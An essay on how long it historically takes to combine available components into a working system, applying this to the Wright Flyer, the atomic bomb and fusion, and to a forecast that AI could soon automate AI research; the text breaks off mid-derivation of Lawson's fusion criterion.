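# How long it takes to turn available components into a working system: the historical record and what it implies for AI

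## What integration lag is and how to measure it

Integration lag is the time between when the last necessary part of a system became good enough and when someone got the whole system to work. People often forecast that a technology is near because all its parts already exist. This ingredients argument holds only if the integration lag is short. Historians can look up the lag for existing technologies, at least roughly, so we can test the argument.

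A current example is *Automating AI Research* (2026) by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark reviewed public results on how well AI systems write code, reproduce scientific papers and improve other AI models, and concluded that "all the pieces are in place" for automating the engineering side of building today's AI systems. Clark also forecast a chance of 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, some AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. The argument relies partly on trends, but a good deal of it depends on the components that are already available.

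The idea is more than a century old. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, and argued from them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) that an invention is bound to come once its preconditions are in place. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) points out that if this is true, we would expect inventors to be more or less interchangeable. But Ogburn and Thomas also held that nobody can know inventions in advance. Their argument includes no date, but people who make the everyday version of it add that the invention will come soon.

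A forecaster who accepts the argument only needs to check which components exist. Anyone who doubts it has to ask how long the remaining work takes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but rarely about how hard it is to develop a specific technology, such as nanotechnology. How long that development takes matters because a government that expects a system in two years will prepare differently from one that expects it in twenty.

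### Parts, systems and the formula

A component is a part, material, method or piece of knowledge that a system cannot work without. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) counts objects such as a capacitor, routines such as the polymerase chain reaction (a laboratory method for copying DNA) and skills such as programming in Java. Its model treats a technology as a set of distinct components, like the letters in a word. Repeats count once, so "innovation" has ten letters but only six components. A fixed list determines which combinations are technologies. The model leaves out the work of combining components, so a technology becomes available as soon as its last component does. This is the ingredients argument in its purest form, because it assumes that integration lag is zero.

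Inventors have to combine technologies, often old ones. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), a study of US patents, defines an invention as a set of technologies brought together in a new way, even if all of them are already in use. All the parts of a machine can therefore exist for decades before anyone builds it.

Two events can mark the arrival of a system. The demonstration is the first time the whole system works at all, however badly. The useful system is the first version that people outside the project rely on for its purpose. Early light bulbs that soon burned out were demonstrations. The feasible date is when the last necessary component became good enough.

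Write *T* for the date of the system, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the dates on which each of its *n* components became good enough. Then

$$\text{integration lag} = T - \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

The formula uses the latest component date because a system can't be built until its last component is available, however early the others were ready.

An imaginary machine has three parts, ready in 1876, 1885 and 1896, and it first works in 1903. The feasible date is 1896, when the last part was ready, and the lag to the demonstration is seven years. A historian then finds that the machine also needed a fourth part, which nobody could make well enough until 1902. The feasible date moves to 1902 and the lag shrinks to one year, although nothing about the machine or its builders has changed. The seven years that had looked like slow assembly were six years of waiting for a part and one year of work.

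Adding a part to the list can only move the feasible date later or leave it unchanged, so an incomplete list can make the lag look too long but not too short. A negative lag is a sign that the historian either listed a part that wasn't necessary or set the standard for a part too high.

### Three choices that change the answer

Anyone who uses the formula has to decide which parts to list, what "good enough" means, and whether the lag ends at the demonstration or at the useful system.

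It is easy to leave minor parts off the list. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of invention on the blog The Roots of Progress, once described the Laufmaschine, a forerunner of the bicycle, as a wooden machine with iron tires. Wood and iron are both ancient technologies, so that list makes the bicycle look very late. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford credits a reader, Nick Szabo, with the correction that the machine reportedly ran on brass ball bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential to reduce friction.

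The lag for the computer depends on how reliable its parts had to be. Crawford argues that nobody could have built one before the vacuum tube amplifier, which dates from 1907. ENIAC, the first fully electronic computer, was complete in 1945, which makes the lag 38 years. But ENIAC used more than 17,000 tubes, and its engineers worried about how often they would fail. If it needed more reliable tubes than those of 1907, the computer became feasible later and the lag was shorter. Crawford finds this plausible but is unsure, knowing of no failed attempt with worse tubes that would settle it.

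The standard also depends on the system. Early steam engines had a heavy furnace, usually made of brick. According to *The Steamboat Inventors* (2022), floating that mass was far easier than putting it on wheels, and a moderate-sized ship still had room for paying cargo. A much more compact engine needed high-pressure steam, which took decades to work out. So the steam engine has an earlier date as a component of a boat than as a component of a road vehicle.

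People in the middle of a project also judge loosely whether its components are available. In his 1901 address *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright sorted the difficulties of building a flying machine into three classes and called two of them "already to a certain extent solved". To measure integration lag, a historian has to turn a phrase like that into a year.

For the end date, suppose that outside customers begin to rely on the imaginary machine in 1908. The table adds that date and a stricter standard that moves the third part's date from 1896 to 1900.

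| What counts as a necessary part | Feasible date | Lag to demonstration (1903) | Lag to useful system (1908) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts | 1896 | 7 years | 12 years |
| Three parts, stricter standard for the third | 1900 | 3 years | 8 years |
| Four parts | 1902 | 1 year | 6 years |

The table gives six defensible lags for one machine, from 1 to 12 years. Its columns are not fully independent of its rows, because a part that is good enough for a demonstration may be too weak or too expensive for daily use. Some of the five years between 1903 and 1908 may therefore have been spent waiting for better parts. Clark's forecast has the same two stages. Clark expects a model to train its successor from end to end within a year or two, as a proof of concept on models behind the frontier, and thinks that doing this with frontier models may be harder.

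Unlike forecasters, historians can take the finished machine apart and see what it needed. An engineer in 1896 with three good parts would have believed that the feasible date had come, and would have waited seven years for the machine, whether or not anyone later counted a fourth part as necessary. The one-year lag measures how long it took to join the parts, while the seven-year wait measures how premature it was to think "we have everything we need". People who make the ingredients argument today are in the engineer's position. Both figures are useful as long as they are kept distinct.

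### Where integration stops and diffusion starts

Diffusion is the spread of a useful system through a market or society, and it comes after integration. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives it a separate time scale, from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study of the value of research, divides the delay between science and its effects on growth and health into two gaps. The first is from science to invention, and the second is from invention to broad diffusion.

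Neither gap is an integration lag. The gap from science to invention can include a long wait for components, and the gap from invention to diffusion begins roughly where integration ends. The two can also change at different rates. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose work the study cites, examined when major technologies reached each country and found that the time from invention to first arrival in another country has shrunk, while the time until a technology spreads widely through a country's population may have grown. A forecaster who used a single figure for "how long technologies take" would miss that difference and learn little about when a working system will first exist.

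### Crawford's two gates

So far the clock has started when the parts were ready. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (2022), Jason Crawford argues that this is too early if nobody wants the result. An invention must be technically possible and have a market, or it will not happen. He calls these conditions gates, and starts counting how long people "waited" only when both are open.

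Technical possibility is the broader of the two gates. The Roots of Progress gives examples: the light bulb was possible only after the science of electromagnetism, the airplane only after the internal combustion engine, and the skyscraper only after cheap steel girders. This gate also includes manufacturing methods, since many inventions needed gears, chains and bearings that only precision machining could produce. The market gate is whether someone can make an invention at a price that anyone will pay. Crawford's example of a failure at this gate is the Korean movable-type press, which came before Gutenberg's and had no comparable effect.

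The formula can easily include this rule by measuring the wait from the feasible date or the date a market appeared, whichever is later. If nobody would have paid for the imaginary machine before 1899, the wait with three parts falls from seven years to four. With four parts it stays at one, because the market already existed in 1902. Market dates are much harder to establish than component dates. Histories tend to omit inventions without buyers, as Crawford notes, and it is easy to mistake the date of the first product that sold for the date the market appeared.

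Even with both gates open, Crawford expects a delay. Someone has to get the idea, set aside other projects, find money and help, and work through approaches that fail. How long this takes depends on how much research effort exists, how quickly researchers hear from one another, how large the opportunity is, and whether the invention is taboo. Crawford considers a delay of many years normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier.

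Those are one writer's sense of what is ordinary, and most of the examples behind them are not integration lags. More than 50 years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, but Newcomen's engine already worked and Watt's improved on it. The similar gap between Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism and that of Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse starts at a discovery, when many of the necessary parts did not yet exist. The several years between the first popular smartphones and the first successful ride-hailing apps come closest to an integration lag, since the phone was plausibly the last part to arrive.

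### The argument as a set of premises

With these terms the ingredients argument breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

1. The list of parts is complete.
2. Each part on the list is good enough.
3. Joining the parts is routine.
4. Someone will pay for the work.

Therefore the system will arrive soon.

If the list of parts is complete and every part is good enough, the feasible date has passed. If someone will pay for the system, Crawford's second gate is open too. These premises show only that the integration lag has begun. The conclusion that the system will arrive soon depends entirely on the claim that joining the parts is routine, which amounts to saying that the lag is short.

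Crawford's example of flag signals shows why the list of components must be complete. Crawford was puzzled that navies began signalling with flags only in the late 1700s, since flags are ancient and navies badly needed a way to send messages. The missing component was the telescope, which ships needed to read flags at a distance. Clark thinks AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas, but may not need them to automate its own development, so originality may not belong on the list for AI.

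Measurement can partly settle whether each part is good enough. Clark cites a test in which AI agents fine-tune small language models, that is, train them further to do better at particular tasks. In the spring of 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for models that human researchers had fine-tuned. Clark calls this "already quite meaningful", but someone else could as easily call it half of what the job requires.

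*The Steamboat Inventors* records that putting an engine on a boat did not make a working steamboat. Builders had to consider the hull, engine, transmission and propulsion together so that they worked smoothly with one another. Clark sees AI development as closer to routine, with researchers scaling up a working system, fixing what breaks and scaling it again, and the field only occasionally needing a new idea.

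The last premise requires less than Crawford's market gate, because the money can come from someone other than a customer, such as an army or investors who expect customers later. Clark points to hundreds of billions of dollars going into companies that aim to automate AI research.

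## Aircraft: from the light engine to the Wright Flyer

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made the first sustained and controlled flights in a powered airplane. The airplane had by then been feasible for eighteen years, seven years, or one year, depending on which parts a historian counts as necessary.

### The parts that everyone knew about

The Wright Flyer's basic layout was almost a century old when it flew. Most earlier designers had wanted to copy birds, whose flapping wings provide both lift and thrust. In papers of 1809 and 1810, the English engineer George Cayley separated the two, using a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust. Francis Wenham built the first wind tunnel in 1871, which let experimenters measure the force of moving air on a stationary wing. Nikolaus Otto's four-stroke engine came in 1876, and in the mid-1880s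 Gottlieb Daimler built a petrol engine small and fast enough to drive a vehicle. From 1891 until he died in a crash in 1896, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal showed with glides from hillsides that curved wings could carry a person.

Many people concluded that flight was close. The Wright brothers, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, recalled "unexampled activity" between 1885 and 1900, and high hopes that did not last. Sir Hiram Maxim, a wealthy inventor, spent $100,000 on a steam-driven machine weighing 8,000 pounds. It lifted itself off the ground but failed because its operators could not balance or steer it. Clément Ader's machine, funded by the French government, also failed. Lilienthal and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher both died in experiments, and by 1900 the public ranked believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion.

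It is not clear that more money would have helped. The Wrights paid for their own work out of a bicycle business that, according to Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, brought in at most about $3,000 a year on average.

### How much engine an airplane needed

In level flight an airplane needs enough thrust to balance its drag, and the power this takes is thrust multiplied by speed. NASA's *What is Power?* gives the conversion: one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second. With thrust *F* in pounds and speed *V* in feet per second,

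$$\text{horsepower} = \frac{F \times V}{550}$$

According to *1903 Wright Propellers*, Wilbur calculated that the machine needed 90 pounds of thrust to stay up at 24 miles per hour, which comes to 5.8 horsepower. In December 1903 it flew at a little over 30 miles per hour through the air. At 30 miles per hour, the same thrust takes 7.2 horsepower.

The engine has to supply more than this, because the propellers and the drive chains waste some of its power. The Wrights' propellers turned 66% of the power they received into useful work, and the chains lost about 5%:

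$$\frac{7.2}{0.66 \times 0.95} \approx 11.5 \text{ horsepower}$$

At the slower design speed, the same calculation gives about 9 horsepower. The Wrights' engine sustained 12 horsepower once it had warmed up and, according to *1903 Engine*, weighed 180 pounds. NASA has also published a higher thrust figure for the airplane, 130 pounds at 32 miles per hour. That would take 11 horsepower before losses and nearly 18 from the engine, more than it could sustain, so 90 pounds is the more believable figure for thrust in flight.

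The Flyer had little power to spare. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts the propellers of Samuel Langley, the Wrights' main American rival, at 52% efficiency. With those, the Flyer would have needed 14.6 horsepower and could not have kept up its speed. Power lost in the chains could also have left it short. In the autumn of 1903 Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders and advised the brothers, told them that designers usually allowed for a loss of about 20% in transmission, which would have raised the requirement to 13.6 horsepower. Alarmed, the brothers hung a chain over a sprocket, loaded both ends with bags of sand, and measured how much extra weight it took to move the chain. They again found a loss of 5%.

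Engine builders could already make engines as light as the Wright brothers needed. When Chanute introduced Wilbur's 1901 lecture, he said that gas engines had come down to between 12½ and 15 pounds per horsepower. The brothers asked only for 8 horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower. According to Dayton History Books, they wrote to nearly a dozen companies on 3 December 1902, and most replied that they were too busy. So the brothers built the engine themselves, with their mechanic Charles Taylor doing the machine work. Six weeks after they began the design, a rough version was running on a test block.

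The Wright brothers' engine gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and fell to 12 within a minute, and they later concluded that it had produced less than half the power an engine of its size should. It had no proper carburetor, and its camshaft ran on standard bicycle chain and sprockets. If three people in a bicycle shop could build a good enough engine in a few months, the engine was no longer the binding constraint by 1902.

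Langley, the Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, took the opposite approach with money from the War Department. His assistant Charles Manly built an engine that gave about 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds, or about 4 pounds per horsepower compared with 15 for the Wrights' engine. Hobbs writes that many people had thought such a target impossible. Manly was aboard when the machine left its launching track over the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and fell into the river. A second attempt on 8 December also failed, as White (2025) describes in *What If Bicycles Held the Secret to Human Flight?*

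Some writers blame the launches alone. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, an older biographical account, maintains that later trials proved the machine fully capable of sustained flight. But the trial that people usually cite, in 1914, used an altered machine. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* describes how a visitor named Brewer, posing as a journalist, photographed the changes and exposed them in a letter to the *New York Times*. Even after a good launch, Manly would have been flying with no gliding practice, in a machine that relied on the way its wings were set for sideways balance. Having four times the Wrights' power did not solve either problem.

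### What the Wrights had to add

In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright said that balancing and steering were the only class of difficulty still unsolved. Once someone had worked that out, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived, because all the other difficulties were minor. He was right about control, but the other difficulties were not minor.

Most of the Wrights' rivals did not treat control as a separate component because they expected the machine's shape to keep it balanced. They usually set the wings in a shallow V so that the machine would right itself when it tipped. The Wrights found that this kept the machine rocking from side to side and worked only in calm air. Lilienthal and Chanute did control their gliders, by shifting the pilot's body, but this method could not scale to larger machines. The force of a gust increases with wing area and wind speed, while the pilot's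 weight stays the same.

The brothers gave up on building an aircraft that would right itself and made balance the pilot's job. They used wing warping, in which the pilot twists the wings so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle and gets more lift. The same wind that upsets the aircraft supplies the correcting force, so the two grow at the same rate. In tests of their 1900 glider at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, warping worked much better than shifting the pilot's weight.

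The 1901 glider lifted far less than the published tables predicted. The brothers had nearly doubled the wing area, from 165 to 308 square feet, and copied the curve Lilienthal had used for his tables. By calculation, the glider should have carried itself and its pilot, a total of 240 pounds, in a 17-mile-an-hour wind with the wings tilted up only three degrees. It could not hold up even its own 100 pounds, and its lift seemed to be barely a third of the calculated amount.

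Wilbur's lecture went through the possible causes. Leaky cloth was not one, since a small air-proofed wing lifted no better than an untreated one. But their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, and lift depends on the square of the wind speed. The Smeaton coefficient, a standard figure for the pressure of wind on a flat plate, was at least 20% too large. Lilienthal's value for a curved wing at three degrees was almost 50% above what the brothers' own first tests gave. Together these three errors cut the expected lift to about 42%:

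$$\frac{1}{1.15^2} \times \frac{1}{1.2} \times \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 0.42$$

Stacking one wing above the other reduced lift further, which brings the figure close to the one-third of predicted lift that the brothers had seen. The estimate of how much each cause contributed was provisional. The modern value of the Smeaton coefficient is about 0.0033 rather than 0.005, so that error was larger than they first thought.

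The Wrights then stopped trusting other people's measurements. Recognized authorities differed by 50% even on the pressure of wind blowing straight at a flat plate. Over the winter the brothers tested nearly 50 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, in steps of 2½ degrees from 0 to 45, for a total of some 900 readings. They found more force on a square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which looked absurd and contradicted every earlier measurement. To check it they built a weather vane with two plates set 80 degrees apart. If their table was right, the vane would swing away from pointing straight into the wind until one plate stood at about 30 degrees to it and the other at about 50, and that is what happened.

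The brothers had also learned from the 1901 glider that wing warping had a flaw. The wing with more lift also had more drag, which slowed it until it dropped, and the machine turned the wrong way. A fixed vertical fin at the back made this dangerous. They solved the problem with a rudder that moved together with the wing warping. The 1902 glider had this rudder and wings based on the new tables, and the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides in it that September and October, some against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

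Those glides also gave the Wrights the flying practice that Lilienthal had lacked. They estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The pilot's skill is also a component, because a machine that leaves balance to the pilot cannot fly without it.

That left the propellers, which the brothers had expected to take from marine engineering. But ship designers had only rules of thumb, so the Wrights spent several months working out their own theory, starting from the idea that a propeller is a wing travelling in a spiral. The resulting propellers were 66% efficient, which made a 12-horsepower engine enough.

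The brothers had every part, but putting them together still took twelve weeks. They reached their camp on 25 September 1903. They had to send the propeller shafts back to Dayton for repair because one was flawed, and then the sprockets kept coming loose until the brothers glued them in place with bicycle tire cement. On 28 November a shaft cracked, and Orville went home to make new ones of solid steel, returning on 11 December. None of these faults was fundamental, but each one stopped the project until it was fixed.

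### From 12 seconds to a paying customer

Wilbur tried first, on 14 December, and stalled after 3½ seconds. On the 17th the brothers demonstrated the machine in four flights. Orville's first lasted 12 seconds, and Wilbur's last took 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground. A gust then rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

The Wrights had only partly solved the control problem when they flew in 1903. In 1904 and 1905 they flew from a field near Dayton, and the airplane sometimes tipped over sideways while circling, whatever the pilot did. They did not fully cure this until the end of September 1905. On 5 October Wilbur flew about 24 miles in a little under 40 minutes, and Wright and Wright date the "practical flyer" to that autumn.

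The Wrights then stopped flying for two and a half years. They built new machines, negotiated with possible buyers and resumed tests only in May 1908, to prepare for a US government contract for an airplane that could carry two people and enough fuel for 125 miles at 40 miles an hour. Wilbur flew in public in France that August, and Orville flew for the Army near Washington in September. Lienhard, an engineer who studies invention, says the airplane had existed for about five years before the public really knew of it. The Army received its first airplane in 1909.

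The 1905 machine flew well, but nobody outside the project relied on it yet, so the Army's purchase in 1909 is the earliest reasonable date for a useful system. The table gives the lag in years from three possible dates of feasibility.

| Feasible date | First flights (1903) | Practical Flyer (1905) | Public flights (1908) | Army's first airplane (1909) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler's light engine, about 1885 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 24 |
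| Lilienthal's last glides, 1896 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Glider with full control, 1902 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Leaving control off the list of components would date feasibility to 1896 at the latest, seven years before the first flight. The one-year figure is the time the Wrights took to add power to a glider that already worked. Some of the lag in the last two columns has nothing to do with engineering, since the brothers did not fly for 31 months of it.

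### What informed people predicted

In the summer of 1901, after disappointing glider trials, Wilbur Wright told Orville that people would not fly for another fifty years, as he recalled in a 1908 speech. Few people knew more about the problem, but the brothers flew in 1903. Within weeks of the remark, Wilbur told engineers in Chicago that only one major difficulty remained. He had lost faith in the existing lift tables, and the brothers then replaced them with their own.

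Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of the time, thought the obstacle lay in nature. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, he pointed out that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine able to carry a person would need a new metal or a new force.

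The scaling rule is correct, and the Wrights had met a version of it as boys, when their larger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse than the original. But Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that it applies only to copies of the same design, and Newcomb accepted this without changing his conclusion. The metal Newcomb wanted would have made a sheet 20 meters on each side and a millimeter thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. The Flyer had about 47 square meters of cloth on a braced frame, roughly an eighth of that area, and weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, according to figures in the letter *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. Newcomb had listed a part that the airplane did not need, and a feasible date that depended on it would have come after the first flight.

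Newcomb also asked how a pilot held up only by speed could come down safely. The Wrights had been landing gliders at more than 20 miles an hour since 1900 without injury. Newcomb published the argument again in a magazine on 22 October 1903, as *They Wouldn't Believe* notes, and in a book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). The book still held that "no possible combination of known substances" could make a practical flying machine, although Wilbur had flown 24 miles in one before it was published.

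The press judged the prospects for flight by Langley's failures. Two days after Manly's first fall into the Potomac, the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years. The figure was a joke based on how long birds took to evolve, so it is more evidence of the mood than a forecast. On 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, the paper urged Langley to stop wasting time and money on the subject (Futility Closet, *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). Scientists and engineers could be nearly as dismissive. Wikipedia's *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* lists the physicist Lord Kelvin and the chief engineer of the US Navy among the pessimists.

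The optimists of the 1890s expected powered flight about a decade too early, and in 1903, the year the Wrights flew, many experts were still saying it would never happen. The sceptics were watching the most expensive project, and few of them knew about the Wrights' thousand glides on a remote beach, which should have changed their minds.

### How early could someone have built one?

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology at Construction Physics, has estimated how much earlier each of a long list of inventions could have come. He judges that the Flyer was barely possible in the late 1880s and straightforward between 1895 and 1903. The first flight, in 1903, came about 15 years after the late 1880s and about 8 years after 1895.

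The engine record supports the earlier half of this. Daimler's engines of the 1880s produced only a horsepower or two, and a Flyer needed 9 to 12. A builder in 1888 would have had to use steam or develop a special engine at great expense, so "barely" seems the right word.

"Straightforward" is harder to accept as a description of the problem people faced at the time. Ader, Pilcher and Langley all tried to build a powered airplane between 1895 and 1903, and none of them succeeded. The Wrights' rivals also struggled after the news got out. Early in 1904 a French experimenter wrote that the pause at Kitty Hawk gave the French six months' respite, and that a lighter machine with only 6 horsepower ought to fly too. Chanute passed his words on to Wilbur. Alberto Santos-Dumont made the first officially observed airplane flights in Europe in the autumn of 1906, nearly three years after the Wrights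 first flew, and these were short hops in a straight line.

But Potter's word does fit the materials. Wing warping and a movable rudder need wood, cloth and wire, all of which Lilienthal had. The wind tunnel had been invented thirty years before the Wrights built theirs, and the two brothers worked out their propeller theory in a few months. Someone who already knew what the Wrights knew in 1903 could have built a Flyer in 1895 with little trouble, provided they had a good enough engine.

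The builders of 1895 didn't know which problem to work on, and no list of available parts could have told them. Very few people were trying to find out. The Wright brothers, working mostly in the quiet months of their bicycle business, went from their first glider to powered flight in a little over three years. If Maxim had spent his money on gliders and wind tunnels, the airplane might well have come in the 1890s.

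## The atomic bomb and fusion power: a fast integration and an unfinished one

Unlike the Wright brothers, who spent most of their three years finding out what an airplane needed, the physicists who proposed an atomic bomb knew early on that the missing component was the explosive. When President Roosevelt gave the project his first, tentative approval in January 1942, nobody had made even a gram of it. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert three and a half years later. Fusion power draws on the same nuclear physics, and people have worked on it since the 1950s, but no plant sells electricity from it.

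### A bomb on paper

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus was splitting, as Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei.

A chain reaction dies out in a small lump of uranium because too many neutrons escape through the surface. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as the lump loses them.

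Early in 1940 Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls how large the critical mass would be for pure uranium-235, the isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimeters on average before hitting a nucleus. That gave a critical sphere 2.1 centimeters in radius, weighing 600 grams.

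The modern figure is about 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls overestimated how readily a neutron splits a nucleus, so the radius they calculated was about four times too small. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their mass was more than seventy times too small. Reed nevertheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024).

The memorandum was an early case of arguing from available components to a working system. "Effective methods for the separation of isotopes have been developed recently," Frisch and Peierls wrote, and they sketched a plant of 100,000 tubes that would make 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. That plant would need ten days to make enough for the one-kilogram bomb they had in mind, but 460 days to make a full critical mass at the modern figure of 46 kilograms. They also left out a component. They expected stray neutrons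 from cosmic rays to set the bomb off, but Los Alamos, the project's design laboratory, later had to develop a special neutron source to do so at the right moment.

### What the money bought

Besides uranium-235, the project pursued a second explosive, plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which showed that such a reactor could work. Roosevelt gave final approval that month.

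The first cost estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, roughly fifteen times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). It had spent less than 1% of that by the end of 1942. Spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, according to monthly figures from the official history that a reader posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The B-29 bomber cost more than the project, about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

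The project spent a large part of its money on doing the same job in several ways at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it built plants for three methods of enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. One method bent a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field, so that the lighter ones landed separately. Another, used at the K-25 plant, pushed uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The third was a version of thermal diffusion, which Frisch and Peierls had thought the only practical method. It raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7% to less than 1%, and mainly fed the other two. By 1945 engineers were running all three in sequence. The project also made plutonium in reactors at Hanford, Washington, because nobody could be sure that either fuel would be ready in time.

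Wellerstein found that the Manhattan Project went from little more than talk in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 employees 22 months later. People quit constantly, and construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workers in an average month. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000 people. That is close to the number of hires up to the end of 1946 and probably counts some workers twice. Wellerstein's own estimate for the period up to August 1945 is about 485,000, or one American in 250. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand at most. Nearly everyone else built or ran the plants that made the missing part, the fissile material.

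### The gun that would not work with plutonium

The simplest way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of fissile material into another, so that two pieces below the critical mass become one piece above it. Los Alamos planned to use this gun design for both uranium and plutonium. The alternative, implosion, would squeeze a single ball of fissile material with explosive charges around it. William "Deke" Parsons, who ran the work on bomb assembly, gave implosion a low priority.

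Plutonium seemed ready for use in a bomb. The physicist Emilio Segrè spent a year in a cabin near Los Alamos testing tiny amounts made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, as Richard Rhodes describes in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb*. Both theory and early measurements indicated that either uranium or plutonium would detonate in a properly designed bomb, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*.

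But the chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor would differ from plutonium made in a cyclotron. Plutonium left in a reactor for a long time tends to absorb an extra neutron and turn into plutonium-240, which often splits by itself and releases neutrons. In a gun, these neutrons would start the chain reaction too early, and the two pieces of plutonium would melt before they met. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240, because it is the same element as the rest.

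Measurements on plutonium from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the laboratory dropped the plutonium gun. Plutonium was a good explosive and the gun was a good way to assemble a uranium bomb, but the two did not work together. A list of which parts were ready would not have shown this. Hanford, which had taken a large share of the budget, was about to produce material that no existing bomb design could use.

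Implosion got round the problem because it was much faster. It also needed less explosive. The critical radius shrinks in proportion as the density rises, so the critical mass, which is density times the radius cubed, falls with the square of the density:

$$\text{critical mass} \propto \rho \times \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If the charges could squeeze the metal to twice its density, a quarter of the usual critical mass would be enough, but squeezing it evenly was difficult. Seth Neddermeyer had been trying in relative obscurity, with poor results, until the mathematician John von Neumann suggested late in 1943 that much higher speeds would make the collapse more symmetrical. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* describes an implosion weapon as still "a long shot" in the summer of 1944. That July, J. Robert Oppenheimer reorganized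 the laboratory he directed, assigning the implosion design to one division and the explosives to another.

On 7 August 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, promised implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well, and a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945. The Trinity test of the plutonium bomb was on 16 July 1945, sixteen days after that quarter ended and one day short of a year after the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Once the managers knew exactly which parts were missing, they could forecast to within weeks. They had to discard the estimates they had given the President in 1943, before they knew about plutonium-240.

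Trinity came six years and seven months after the discovery of fission and a little over five years after the memorandum. But the integration lag to that demonstration was at most a few months, because the last necessary components, enough plutonium and a working implosion system, were ready only in 1945. The useful system followed within three weeks, and *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives the bomb as the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are nearly useless. Most of what the Manhattan Project did quickly was make parts, though people cite it as proof that enough effort can assemble anything quickly.

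### What a fusion reactor has to reach

Fusion joins light nuclei, usually those of the two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. The United States produced fusion on a large scale in November 1952, in a device that used a fission bomb to heat and compress the fuel. Research on fusion reactors was already under way. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion within two decades.

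In the same year the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a reactor would have to achieve. The fuel must be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Fusion heats the plasma, and the plasma constantly leaks heat. Two nuclei have to meet in order to fuse, so the heating rises with the square of the density *n*. Between roughly 100 and 200 million degrees, it also rises with about the square of the temperature *T*. The heat stored in the plasma is proportional to *nT*, and if the plasma takes a time *τ* to lose it, the leak is proportional to *nT*/*τ*. The fuel keeps itself hot when the heating at least matches the leak:

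$$n^2T^2 \gtrsim C\,\frac{nT}{\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad nT\tau \gtrsim C$$

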